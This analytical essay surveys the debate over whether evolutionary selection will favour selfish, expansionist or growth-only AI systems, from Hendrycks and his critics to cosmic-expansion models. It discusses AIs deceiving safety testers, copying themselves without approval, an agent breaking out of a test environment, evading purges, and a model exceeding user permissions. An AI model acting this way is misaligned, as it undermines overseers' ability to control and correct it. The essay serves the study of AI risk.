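A far-sighted agent with any goal might work out how developers choose which systems to copy, and stop when told to so that it spreads. If every agent did this, differences in their goals wouldn't affect their growth. The strategy-stealing assumption implies this, since it holds that agents with any values can adopt the most competitive strategy. Someone who expects power-seeking variants to win therefore has to show that their disposition gives them an advantage that other variants can't or won't imitate, under the rules that determine which systems people copy and which systems can copy themselves.

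## The dispute over natural selection among AI systems

In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued that natural selection will favour AIs over humans. The theorems about power do not show why power-seeking systems would multiply faster than others, and his argument is the best-known attempt to explain why. He expects AIs to evolve selfish behaviour, as most animals have. An economist, several biologists and two philosophers have since joined the dispute, which is mostly about who or what determines which AI systems multiply.

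### Three premises

Hendrycks starts from the claim that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions of variation, heredity and differential propagation, and his main critics accept this claim. Heredity requires only that successive versions resemble each other. Even when a company trains a new model from scratch, it resembles earlier models because developers reuse successful architectures, datasets and training environments. Agents can also imitate earlier agents.

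Hendrycks then argues that competition weakens human control over selection. In his scenario, companies check their AIs' work carefully at first, then less and less as months pass without any need for correction. They begin to give the AIs open-ended orders, access to bank accounts, and the power to hire and fire. Companies that hold back lose to competitors that don't. Once AIs design the next generation of AIs, the original designers' intentions matter little. He sees the same trend in the history of the field. Engineers could inspect the explicit rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, but they understand much less about the deep-learning systems that came later.

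The remaining premise is that natural selection tends to produce selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others. Hendrycks supports it mainly with examples from animals. Male lions kill cubs that other males have fathered, which by one estimate accounts for a quarter of cub deaths. A gene for kindness to all cubs would not last, because its carriers would have fewer cubs of their own. He also argues that the mechanisms by which altruism evolves will not protect people from AIs. Reciprocity, for example, is beneficial only while each side has something to offer, and humans may have little to offer AIs that are far more capable. Kin selection favours altruism towards relatives, and humans are not closely related to AIs.

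The forecast about resources depends on the premise about selfishness, since the other premises could both be true of a population in which the most modest AIs spread. The *Price equation*, which Hendrycks cites as the mathematics behind Lewontin's conditions, makes this explicit. If copies have the same traits as their originals, then in one generation

change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with fitness ÷ average fitness

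The covariance is positive if variants with more of the trait leave more copies, and negative if they leave fewer. Suppose half of a population is expansionist (a trait value of 1) and half is not (0), so the average is 0.5. If expansionists leave 1.2 copies each and the rest leave 1, the covariance is 0.05, the average fitness is 1.1, and the average trait value rises by about 0.045. If expansionists leave 0.8 copies each, the covariance is −0.05 and the average trait value falls by about 0.056. Both populations meet Lewontin's conditions, so those conditions do not determine the direction of change.

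Hendrycks does sketch two mechanisms that could make the covariance positive. First, an agent with more influence and resources is better at achieving its creator's goals, so people will adopt it more widely, or it may pressure them into keeping it. Second, an agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it. It may seldom use them, but it will do better whenever breaking the law is useful and unlikely to be caught.

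These mechanisms are plausible, but their strength depends on circumstances that Hendrycks doesn't measure. In an invented example, lawbreaking lets a model's copies grow by 10% per generation while the number of law-abiding rivals stays constant, but in any generation when somebody exposes the lawbreaking, customers drop 90% of the copies. By the logarithmic measure of fitness, which is the right one when all copies share a risk, selection favors lawbreaking if exposure happens less often than about once in 25 generations. If it happens once in 50, the lawbreakers grow by about 5% per generation over the long run. If it happens once in 20, they shrink by about 2%. So the extra options may help or hurt a variant, depending on how well people police it.

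### What "typically selfish" counts

The lions could illustrate a mechanism or serve as a sample from which to generalise. As a sample, they are open to the same objection as counts of possible goals, because whether "most products of evolution are selfish" depends on the unit we count in. The typical mammal is wild if we count species, but the philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the total mass of mammals. Much of that mass is livestock, whose breeding people control.

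The sample is also biased in a way that matters for AI. Wild animals have to find their own food and turn it into offspring. Boudry and Friederich accept that there are good theoretical reasons why selfishness has evolved so often, because almost any organism leaves more descendants if it stays alive and gathers resources. A well-fed lioness, for example, can raise more cubs. The strength of this explanation doesn't depend on how many species we know of.

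Gathering resources may not lead to more copies of an AI system whose developers pay for its computing power and decide how many copies to run. A customer-service model that made a million dollars would have no more copies than before unless it could spend the money on copying itself or its owners chose to do so. So the frequency of selfishness among animals is weak evidence about AIs until we know whether AIs can turn the resources they gather into copies.

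The word "selfish" adds a further difficulty. Biologists sometimes call genes selfish, but only as a metaphor, meaning that the genes that persist are those that get themselves replicated. Boudry and Friederich note that in this sense we could describe the genes of cocker spaniels as using floppy ears and soft fur to cunningly manipulate breeders. Selection favours this kind of selfishness almost by definition, but a dog with such genes can still be very gentle. Hendrycks's forecast is about AIs that harm people and accumulate power, so selfishness in the metaphorical sense is not enough to support it.

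### Who decides which systems multiply

The economist Tyler Cowen responded to Hendrycks in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*. He wrote that evolutionary biology and economics are both full of models, and asked why Hendrycks, who put the probability of doom above 80%, had leapt to such an extreme conclusion without one. He suggested two things any model should include.

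First, people copy and recommend the AIs that please them. Users already preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, so at least for a while AIs will evolve to please us. Some people may want a ruthless agent, but Cowen doubts that most do, since most employers don't look for ruthless staff. Second, people can write contracts for AIs, as they do for people whose effort they can't observe. If an agent is indifferent to risk, a contract that makes it bear the gains and losses of its own work can in theory achieve the best possible result. An agent that dislikes risk will do less than it should but will usually still do a fair amount. If it did nothing, people would stop investing in it, and it would leave fewer copies.

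Cowen's complaint seems fair. The direction of selection depends on what people choose, and Hendrycks describes those choices in stories, without parameters a reader could vary. (Formal models have since appeared, including one in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*.) But the two suggestions don't settle the question either. An AI can please people without serving them, and Hendrycks expects AIs that merely appear useful to spread. Contracts also raise a problem that Cowen doesn't mention. An AI that responds to payment must want money or something like it, and an expansionist variant could use that payment to grow unless the contract limits what it can buy.

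Boudry and Friederich also start from human choices, but place them within a theory of evolution. They borrow from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats evolution by natural selection as a matter of degree. In the clearest cases, there is plenty of variation, copying is accurate but imperfect, lineages change in small steps, and individuals succeed because of their own traits. Empires are a marginal case because they grow at different rates without clearly reproducing, and so are most computer viruses, which reproduce without mutating. AI development differs from the clearest cases because companies borrow ideas from competitors, which passes traits between lineages, and because engineers often redesign a system in one large step. Most importantly, people with some foresight choose which systems to keep.

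According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks switches between two meanings of "natural selection". He uses Lewontin's conditions to establish that AIs evolve, but dog breeding meets those conditions as well as evolution in the wild does. His evidence that evolution produces selfishness comes only from blind selection, in which nobody chooses what reproduces. Dog breeders have often favoured meekness and obedience, and have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, which produced the opposite of selfishness. Other breeders wanted fighting dogs and succeeded in breeding them.

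By this criterion, AIs remain domesticated as long as people control their reproduction. GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to weed out systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit. They add that domesticated AIs can still be dangerous, since a military that bred AIs for lethality would also have domesticated them.

The objection to Hendrycks's use of "natural selection" is a good one, and it removes his support for the claim that AIs will be selfish under any kind of selection. But human choice doesn't necessarily protect us, because choosing systems for one trait can change others, as when accuracy collapsed in the market where Pilgrim and colleagues charged for tokens. Darwin called it "unconscious selection" when people changed a breed without meaning to, by favouring certain animals. Similarly, if customers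 pay for AIs that complete long projects, and gathering spare computing power and permissions helps AIs do that, the habit could spread without anybody wanting it.

Boudry and Friederich address this worry by looking at other dangerous technologies that companies developed in competitive markets. Flying became much safer because passengers, regulators and courts punished unsafe airlines. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures and led to legal settlements that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became one of the safest sources per unit of energy. These cases refute the idea that competition always erodes safety. However, two technologies that turned out well are not a representative sample, and aviation may be a special case because crashes are very hard to overlook.

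The philosophers acknowledge that AI has a much wider range of uses than these technologies and that its inner workings are harder to understand. They reply that crop breeders worked for centuries without knowing any genetics. Their experiments sometimes went wrong, as when potato varieties turned poisonous, but that did not make selection blind. This is true, but a regulator might worry more than the philosophers do about errors like the poisonous potatoes.

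Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AIs copied themselves without supervision and competed with one another for computing time and money over many generations, the two would expect these AIs to strive for dominance and resist being switched off.

### When people lose control of copying

This case is the subject of *Evolvable AI*, a paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published in April 2026 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). The paper defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. It distinguishes *breeder scenarios*, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from *ecosystem scenarios*, in which selection arises in open environments without human control. The second kind of selection occurs in experiments such as Tierra, where digital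 organisms compete for memory and processing time. As Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* notes, the paper accepts that evolvable AI is less likely to outcompete people for resources if people keep a breeder's control over it.

Both sides therefore agree that the answer depends on who controls copying, but disagree about how secure that control is. The PNAS paper describes some current techniques as edging closer to an ecosystem. Its main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that takes a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the result. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that success on two sets of programming problems, both chosen by people, largely determines which agents produce offspring. He seems to be right about this example, because an agent in the archive gains nothing by acquiring money or servers, neither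 of which would raise its score.

Boudry's opponents have a stronger case about AI models whose weights anyone can download. These models are easy to copy and modify, and many different people do it. Even if the original developer selects for docility, a social media platform may select for engagement, and criminals may select for skill at attacking computers. Boudry answers that this is still selective breeding, even with many breeders. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced the old crop varieties and dog breeds without a central plan, and the lineages diverged because the breeders wanted different things. He thinks such diversity makes convergence on a single selfish type less likely.

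But breeders can also compete. Suppose some users select AIs for pleasant conversation and others select them for profit, and the second group spends its profits on running more copies. Selection for profit will then shape a growing share of the population, even though people choose every copy. This comes close to Hendrycks's premise about competition and does not require any AI to escape. The profitable AIs might not seek resources themselves, since a company can reinvest the earnings of a very passive program.

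People may also control only some of the copying. A variant's fitness then includes both the copies people make and the copies it makes itself with resources it has gained. In the following invented figures, people prefer the restrained variant, and the expansionist variant's success depends on how many copies it can make on its own.

| Variant and setting | Copies people make | Copies it makes itself | Total per generation |
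|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained, in any setting | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Expansionist, with tight control of copying | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Expansionist, with some unsupervised copying | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| Expansionist, with more unsupervised copying | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.20 |

The expansionist variant's share of the population grows when it makes more than 0.10 copies of itself per generation, although people still make most of its copies. At 0.20, it would go from one in a thousand to half the population in about 79 generations. Below 0.10, its share would shrink, even though it copies itself without permission and the other variant never does. Evidence that an AI can copy itself, or that people make nearly all the copies, is therefore not enough to show whether such AIs will take over.

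Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings useful but think regulators will find it hard to apply until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would cover the whole system around a model as well as the model's own capabilities. Two obvious things to measure would be the share of copies that run without anyone's approval and whether that share is higher for variants that seek resources.

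Once AIs are copying themselves in the wild, attempts to remove them may make the problem worse. The PNAS paper compares this to antibiotics, which promote resistance unless they kill every bacterium. Suppose each purge removes 99% of ordinary copies but only half of those that can evade it. Evaders that start as one in a million outnumber the rest after four purges, though their own numbers grow only if they more than double between purges. However, purges select for evasion, and the variants that evade best may not be the ones that seek the most resources. A variant that takes over many servers is easier to notice than one that uses a little spare capacity on each of a few machines, so purges might well favour variants that use fewer resources.

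Boudry thinks that self-copying AIs will probably get loose at some point, by accident or on purpose, and supports measures to prevent it. But he expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome. Parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. A commenter on his essay adds that feral dogs still wag their tails because they descend from animals that people bred to be friendly. AIs might likewise stay docile for a time. By the share rule, however, a docile starting population only delays the spread of a fitter type.

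### Traits that testers miss

In July 2026 PNAS published a letter in which Boudry condensed his objections. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but said the paper overstated how close we are to it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that even breeding under human control can go wrong. Breeders can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, which limits how well they can test for rare catastrophic failures.

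A model that does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks has a 90% chance of getting through a 10,000-task test without doing it. If customers give its copies ten million tasks a day, they will do it about a hundred times daily. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that selecting by behaviour carries some risk, but points out that dog breeders did the same for thousands of years.

The selection claim depends on whether the hidden trait affects fitness. Testers can't select against a tendency to seize resources if they never see it. That weakens one of the forces that could hold an expansionist variant back, but something must still make the variant multiply faster than its rivals for it to win by selection. The tendency might spread by accompanying a trait that people want or by producing extra copies after release, or it might just drift.

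Selection could favor deceptive AI systems if they pass tests that honest ones fail. Müller and colleagues argue that deception gives AIs leverage over people, which AIs could use to gain further capabilities, including the ability to reproduce with heritable variation. Boudry replies that apparent deception in language models is an imitation of human text. Genes can deceive in the biologist's sense because their future numbers depend on whether the deception works, but a deployed model's propagation does not depend on whether it fools anyone.

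That last claim is too strong, because false outputs can affect how widely people use a model even if it wants nothing and has no sense of itself. If two models are equally dangerous and one gives safety testers reassuring answers, the developer is more likely to release that one and build the next model from it. Boudry's other reply is stronger. He notes that laboratories usually retrain a model that appears deceptive, so detected deception probably lowers fitness. To judge the overall effect, we would need to know how much deception goes undetected.

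In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich object to the scenario in which a selfish AI hides its motives from its breeders. The AI must already be selfish to have a reason to hide, so the scenario can't explain how selfishness evolved. For natural selection to produce selfishness, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without the designers ever managing to correct the trend. But a population might contain some selfish systems for another reason, such as a flaw in training, and selection could then act on them.

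The PNAS reply also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they did so by exploiting weaknesses in their host machines. Müller and colleagues say this copying did not result from evolution but makes a transition to an ecosystem scenario possible. A commenter on Boudry's later post made a similar point about the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In that attack, agents running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment. The commenter thought the boundary between domesticated and feral had collapsed.

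These incidents are good evidence about capability, so lack of skill need not keep the unsupervised column in the table at zero. They don't show whether systems that behave this way end up with more descendants, and people have strong reasons to prevent that. Boudry endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild, so the two sides differ little on that policy, but they disagree about the burden of proof. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, which says that uncertainty is no excuse for delay when the harm could be irreversible. Boudry answers that this principle has caused harm by holding back nuclear energy and vaccines. That argument is about what to do under uncertainty and has no bearing on which variants are fitter.

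### Useful to people or able to do without them

The strongest statement of the opposite forecast is Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026). He argues that people select technologies for their usefulness, which in a chatbot means satisfying its users, and that this selection makes AI submissive rather than selfish or dominant. One stage of training selects for user satisfaction directly by reinforcing the responses that human raters prefer. The likely fault of such a system is sycophancy, and Heylighen worries about chatbots that confirm vulnerable people's delusions.

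Heylighen connects this to a difference between machines and living things. An organism has to keep producing its own parts, and dies if it fails to take in food and energy. Over billions of years, natural selection has given organisms an internal drive to do so, and competition for scarce resources has made that drive selfish. An AI system produces answers for somebody else. A data centre's staff and hardware supply its electricity, and if the supply failed, the system would simply stop. He concludes that nothing in the selective pressures or learning algorithms that shape AI would make it desire power.

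This account is better than a list of examples because it explains how hunger for resources evolved in animals and why AI might lack it. But what counts as useful depends on what the user wants. A person who wants help with a letter and a person who wants an agent to run a profitable business both select for usefulness, and the second may get a system that persistently acquires money, accounts and computing power. That system could obey its owner perfectly and still count as expansionist by its behaviour. Submissiveness to users also doesn't protect anyone else. And the observation that AI does nothing to secure its own resources describes how people have built and run most systems so far. The experiments on self-copying suggest that this could change.

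Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen have developed an argument called *substrate-needs convergence*, which concerns AI that no longer depends on people. They imagine machines that make and maintain their own hardware. The parts of such a system would vary, and they would affect their surroundings in more ways than any controller could predict. Parts whose effects happened to preserve them or produce more of their kind would become more common. Over time, the system would therefore change its surroundings to suit artificial hardware, whose needs differ greatly from those of living bodies. This could happen even if no AI wanted it and the designers had given the system harmless goals.

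The argument doesn't count goals, so the objections to counting arguments don't apply to it. Its premise is that, without human maintenance, selection favors effects that help the hardware persist. Its most questionable step is the claim that no controller could correct the drift. Boudry and Friederich instead think highly capable AIs would plan their own development with more foresight than humans have ever had, leaving little room for blind selection. A controller doesn't have to predict every effect if it can remove harmful variants faster than they multiply. The outcome therefore depends on how fast they multiply and how quickly the controller notices them, and neither side gives these rates.

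The two forecasts could also both be right at different times. While people supply the hardware and electricity, usefulness to people is a large part of a variant's fitness. It would matter less as machines took over that supply, and a trait that had helped a variant spread might then hold it back.

### Developers as breeders

How much could we learn about this dispute from one developer's decision? In a hypothetical case, a company in a fierce commercial race plans to release a new model, but finds in internal tests that the model sometimes goes beyond what its users have permitted. The company withholds the model from the public, at considerable cost.

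This would be the kind of selection that Boudry and Friederich describe, and it would be evidence against the claim that competition has already removed human control over which AIs spread. It would also be evidence against a simple version of the opposing view, because a process meant to produce useful and obedient systems would have produced one that overstepped its limits.

Neither side could conclude much more from such a case. Applying the Price equation requires comparing how often developers release models that overstep and models that don't, and how many copies each kind then leaves. We learn nothing from one failed test about models that have the same fault but passed, or about developers who would have released the model that failed. The company can also reuse a shelved model's data and training methods, so some of its traits may reach a successor that people do copy. Nor does exceeding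 a permitted scope show that a model seeks resources, since it might do so to finish a task sooner and keep nothing for itself.

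## Values that aim only at growth

Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs would probably come to strive for dominance if they copied themselves without supervision for many generations. Other writers consider the extreme case in which no breeder is left, and ask whether a value system that aims only at growth would displace all the others. They usually set the argument in space, where competitors have no customers or regulators to please and just race for territory.

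### From the cosmic commons to digital minds

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled such a race. Settlers send seeds, probes that can build a colony, to "oases" such as stars. Each colony grows and then launches its own seeds, most of which fail on the way. Whoever lands first keeps the oasis. The colonists' values differ or mutate, and each colony is free to act on its own.

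Suppose a colony at the very front of the wave launches 1,000 seeds and two of them start new colonies. Its line doubles every generation, so some of its descendants could leave a little sooner or fly a little farther, lose more seeds, and still not die out. Those that do pull ahead and become the new front. This continues until only one seed per colony survives on average. The front then moves at the highest average speed that a line of settlers can sustain, and colonists who spend their resources on anything else fall behind.

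Settlers can spread faster by waiting to launch seeds. Hanson finds that if seeds run a constant risk per unit of distance, colonies at the front should launch none until their own growth has begun to slow, because waiting gives them many more seeds to send.

In the 1998 paper, settlers who fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences and continue to chase the front, so the wave leaves few inhabitants behind it. In Hanson's later paper, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), colonies can stay competitive even if they occasionally leave a tiny fraction of their resources to people who stay put, and those people fill the region behind the front. Selection against such a small diversion is weak, so Hanson expects the character of the stayers to be somewhat arbitrary. Since most settled space eventually lies far behind the front, the values that win at the front may not be the ones that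 shape most of the territory. He gave at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a similar worry about digital minds in a 2004 essay on the future of human evolution and in later work. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* takes from him an extreme case in which digital minds lose the capacity for conscious experience because it does not help them compete economically. Assadi calls an outcome an "evolutionary future" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of farming may be a precedent. Early farmers were less well nourished than hunter-gatherers and had more diseases, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory.

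Assadi names three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a defensive advantage large enough for each community to ignore its competitors. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when none of these exists, its probability is at least the probability that none exists. For example, if each has a 50% chance of existing given that the previous ones do not, the lower bound is 12.5%. But this bound covers all evolutionary futures, and a growth-only value system need not prevail in every one of them.

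### Carlsmith on races and on values that cannot compete

In a talk in July 2025, Carlsmith asked whether good values can survive competition in the very long run. He assumed that human workers cannot, because advanced machines will eventually do almost any job more efficiently. But human values might stay competitive if highly capable AIs worked on their behalf, just as parents who hire a guard can protect their children without being good at fighting. Carlsmith also assumed that people had solved the problem of getting AIs to pursue the values we intend, and asked whether good values would still be at a disadvantage because of what they require.

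Carlsmith thinks discussions of this subject often conflate two problems. One is a race that all sides would rather avoid. Two countries may build up arsenals because each fears the other, although both would prefer to spend the money elsewhere. Settlers who burn up stars to outrun one another may be in the same position, provided that each wants the stars for something. Everyone in such a race would gain from an agreement to slow down. Carlsmith is optimistic that better technology for making credible commitments will help people and AIs reach many of these agreements.

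The other problem arises when the *strategy-stealing* assumption fails. The assumption is that an agent can copy whatever strategy a rival would use to gain resources, even if the two have different values. The name comes from the mathematics of games. In noughts and crosses, the second player cannot have a strategy that guarantees a win, because the first player could make any opening move and then copy that strategy, and an extra mark never hurts. Writers on AI were discussing the idea by 2017, and Paul Christiano wrote an essay about it in 2019. For example, a utilitarian AI competing with one that wants as many paperclips as possible can gather resources, fight and make deals exactly as its rival would, and differ only at the end, when it creates happy lives instead of paperclips. If agents can always do this, one that begins with a tenth of all resources should expect to end up with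 about a tenth, whatever it values.

Carlsmith's main counterexample is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. He regretted the label during the discussion because it makes such agents sound like pests. A paperclip maximiser that reaches a galaxy wants to turn it into paperclips. A locust would burn the whole galaxy if that got it to the next one 1% faster. An agent with other plans for the galaxy can't do the same without destroying what it came for. It also can't offer the locust a deal in which both slow down, because the locust doesn't see the burning as a loss.

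He lists other ways good values could be at a disadvantage. Agents with moral rules against lying or stealing might lose to agents without them. The most competitive strategy might involve suffering or tyranny, which only some agents mind. Good agents may have to protect fragile biological humans, or may spend resources making sure their successors share their values. Agents that stop to reflect might lose to agents that don't, even if the winners are making mistakes by their own standards.

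The usual remedy is to prevent such competitors from arising, or from growing strong enough to matter. Carlsmith finds this frightening, because a power that could do it could also impose tyranny or permanent stagnation. He still concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of such prevention, at least against locust-like values. He is less sure that a locust world would be worthless, because its inhabitants would have to be extremely intelligent to build spacecraft and beat their rivals, and consciousness may come with intelligence.

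### One variant is enough

An audience member asked whether strategy-stealing might fail in favour of good values as often as against them. Carlsmith conceded that his argument is slightly unfair, because he can search all possible value systems for one that beats ours, and actual competition may never produce that system.

The concession makes clear that the argument requires only that *some* value system be able to outgrow the rest, whatever *most* value systems are like. Such a system can be rare among the possible ones, as long as somebody builds it. Hanson similarly thinks his own model might describe the frontier very well with just one or two colonists determined to win no matter what, given enough generations.

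Belrose and Pope's critique doesn't apply, since the argument doesn't infer what will happen from the number of possibilities. Under the share rule, a tiny starting share only delays the winner. But the conclusion follows only if five conditions all hold. A growth-only variant must arise, others must not shut it out, and its descendants must keep its values. Burning resources must also make it appreciably faster, and there must be enough time and space for the difference in speed to matter.

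Carlsmith remarks that competitiveness may not be a single ranking. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. Among value systems, A might beat B and B might beat C, while C beats A. Every value system could then have a rival that beats it, with no overall winner.

### Whether such a variant would arise and last

Someone could create a growth-only system on purpose, but it is unclear why they would. Carl Shulman points out that the first interstellar launches would require enormous resources. Probes that only make more probes would not excite potential backers, whereas backers could be promised a return from probes that will eventually build something.

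Such a system could also arise by mutation. Carlsmith suspects that agents may gain a small advantage with each step towards valuing power or growth for its own sake. However, computers can correct errors by comparing redundant copies of their data, so Shulman expects meaningful mutations to be many orders of magnitude rarer than in living things. Assadi adds that much of the change in human values happens because people die and their successors disagree with them. AI systems need not die, and if their goals did drift, it might be possible to reset them to an earlier state.

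Accurate copying makes it harder for a growth-only variant to arise but easier for it to keep its values. The argument therefore requires enough variation at the start and accurate enough copying later. Both can hold if the first settlers already have different values, as in Hanson's model. They are harder to meet if a single civilisation sends out all the probes and checks their copying carefully.

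Hanson thinks such a civilisation could shut out a settler that broke the rules, but only for a limited period. While the home system is still growing and inventing quickly, later and richer expeditions can overrun an early deviant. Once growth slows and everybody has the same technology, settlers who are far enough ahead are safe from reprisals, because nothing can chase them faster than light. He imagines a stable central government that spends a million years ensuring that all colonists have nearly the same personality and suppress any departures from it. That would be very demanding. Inspecting probes before they leave might be less so, but it would depend on copying being as reliable as Shulman expects.

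### How much speed burning could buy

Shulman imagines a contest between a civilisation that wants to fill the universe with happy lives and one that only wants to expand. He argues that the first can expand almost exactly as fast, because it can postpone everything it cares about until it has reached the most distant accessible galaxies. The only extra thing its probes need to carry is an instruction about what to do then, or to obey later orders. Since each probe would also carry vast stores of data and heavy machinery, he guesses that the instruction might slow it by a trillionth. After the faster probe had travelled 10 billion light years, the slower one would be a hundredth of a light year behind. Chance variations in the distances between stars would matter far more.

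This seems a good reply to the worry that having other goals is itself a burden, but only a partial reply to Carlsmith's worry about burning. The patient civilisation would also burn early galaxies if this won it more galaxies later, so it would have less left at the end. But it would have no reason to burn the last ones, since no galaxies would remain to reach. The two strategies therefore differ mainly towards the end of the race, when a lead in speed gains the least territory.

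Burning more resources also brings diminishing gains in speed. Accelerating a kilogram to 99% of the speed of light takes about 4.7 times as much energy as accelerating it to 90%, for a 10% gain in speed. Going from 99% to 99.9% takes another 3.5 times as much and gains only 0.9%. A probe that has to carry fuel for braking needs still more energy. All serious expanders may therefore fly at nearly the same speed, however much they are willing to burn.

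Their overall progress also depends on how long they stop to build new probes. Suppose they all fly at 99% of the speed of light and stop for 100 years at a time, but one settler burns extra resources to shorten each stop by a tenth. If the stops are 10 light years apart, this settler advances about 10% faster than its rivals. If they are a million light years apart, the gain is about one part in 100,000.

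Hanson assumes many short hops, and explicitly rules out probes that can cross a million light years quickly and reliably in one voyage. *Space races*, a study of how fast a civilisation could settle the universe, points out that short hops mean many generations, which give evolutionary pressure time to act. In the long-range model that it contrasts with Hanson's, settlement takes few generations and limited resources, so competition within a civilisation might lead to different strategies. The case for burning the commons therefore depends to a surprising degree on the range of the best possible probe, an engineering question that nobody can answer yet.

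### How far either side can reach

Even a real difference in speed matters only over large distances. Suppose that two settlers start at the same time from places a distance L apart, that one is 1% faster, and that whoever arrives first keeps the territory. The slower settler gets every place that is more than 1% farther from its rival's starting point than from its own. These places form a ball with a radius of about 50 L. Measured from the slower settler's starting point, the ball's edge is about L/2 away in the rival's direction and 100 L away in the opposite direction, where the faster settler catches up after covering 101 L. The faster settler takes everything outside the ball if it doesn't have to make a detour around it.

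Which settler does better overall depends on how far either can go. The table shows the slower settler's share of the space within a given distance of the midpoint between them.

| Greatest distance that settlers can reach | Slower settler's share |
|---|---|
| 10 L | 46% |
| 50 L | 31% |
| 100 L | 13% |
| 1,000 L | 0.01% |

The expansion of our universe is carrying distant galaxies away from us, which limits how far a civilisation can spread. Shulman puts the limit at a few billion light years. Without a limit, a civilisation with any lasting advantage in speed would eventually win almost everything. With it, the value of the advantage depends on how far apart the competitors start. If two civilisations start a billion light years apart, they can reach only a few times that distance, and a 1% advantage in speed hardly matters. If they start at neighbouring stars, 10 light years apart, the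 same advantage is decisive.

For a small fractional advantage e, the radius of the slower settler's ball is about L/(2e). If the neighbours can reach 10 billion light years, an advantage of one part in a billion would cut the slower one's share to about an eighth. An advantage of one part in a trillion, like the one Shulman estimates for the extra instruction, would leave the split almost even.

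Variants that leave from the same planet have no distance between them, but a head start has a similar effect. If a settler leaves one year before a rival that is 1% faster, and both travel at close to the speed of light, the slower settler keeps a region about 100 light years in radius. The order in which AI variants set out could matter a great deal if their speeds are almost equal, but very little otherwise.

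All these figures assume that settlers can hold what they reach. Hanson assumes this too, because an invader must move its forces across interstellar space while the defender can draw on a whole star system. Long-range weapons might destroy an oasis with little effort, but they would not capture its resources. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the probability that defenders have the advantage at about 80%, and so estimated that ignoring locusts would lose only about 20% of the future's value in expectation. As a counterargument, the same commenter suggested that the most efficient structures in space may be too large to dodge an attack, so defenders could not safely use them. These are guesses about technology that does not exist, and Carlsmith was surprised at how confident people are about them.

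If attackers had the advantage, a speed difference would no longer decide the outcome, and peaceful settlers would have to keep matching the locusts' weapons. If defenders have the advantage, settlers with other values can keep their territory, but nobody can remove a growth-only system from territory it has taken.

### What expansion reveals about values

If strategy-stealing holds, selection favours expansionist behaviour without favouring any particular final values. Suppose that, of 100 founders, 60 have no interest in expanding, 38 expand as fast as possible in order to build something later, and two want growth for its own sake. Competition could eliminate the 60 and leave the 40 expanders with everything. But the growth-only founders would make up only 5% of the survivors, because they started as two of the 40 and grew no faster than the other 38.

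Probability theory leads to the same conclusion. If two value systems are equally likely to lead to expansion, observing expansion doesn't change their relative odds. Someone who sees a rapidly expanding AI and infers that it probably values growth for its own sake must therefore already have had a reason to think such values common. If the reason is that so many possible values would make an AI expand, they are relying on the counting argument again, and still face the problem of how to divide values into types.

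The result changes if growth-only values give even a small advantage of their own. If the two founders multiply 1% faster per generation than the other 38, their share of the survivors rises from 5% to 50% in about 296 generations. Selection would then favor a particular final value, and the 1% advantage would be the evidence for that. Anyone who predicts that growth-only values in particular will win has to show that other expanders can't fully copy them.

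Not every agent can copy the winning strategy. An agent that cares only about the near future won't postpone its rewards for billions of years, and one that wants to leave other stars untouched can't settle them. Selection would remove such values, but many others would remain, including any that allow an agent to wait. Another commenter on Carlsmith's talk suggested that people disagree about strategy-stealing partly because "values" can mean either the strategies by which something survives and spreads, such as an animal's drives, or goals unrelated to its survival. Selection for expansion shapes those strategies almost by definition, but it affects the unrelated goals only where they change what an agent does.

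### Millidge's case for recognisable values

In a December 2025 talk, the AI researcher Beren Millidge disputed the assumption that harsh competition reduces all values to a desire for growth. His first example was plankton, which have competed fiercely for light in a fairly uniform ocean for a very long time without a single super-plankton replacing the rest. One reason is that an organism that uses energy for one ability has less for others, which favours specialisation. Each species also creates opportunities for new ones. When one species becomes very common, others gain by evolving ways to exploit or resist it, which reduces its advantage. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection.

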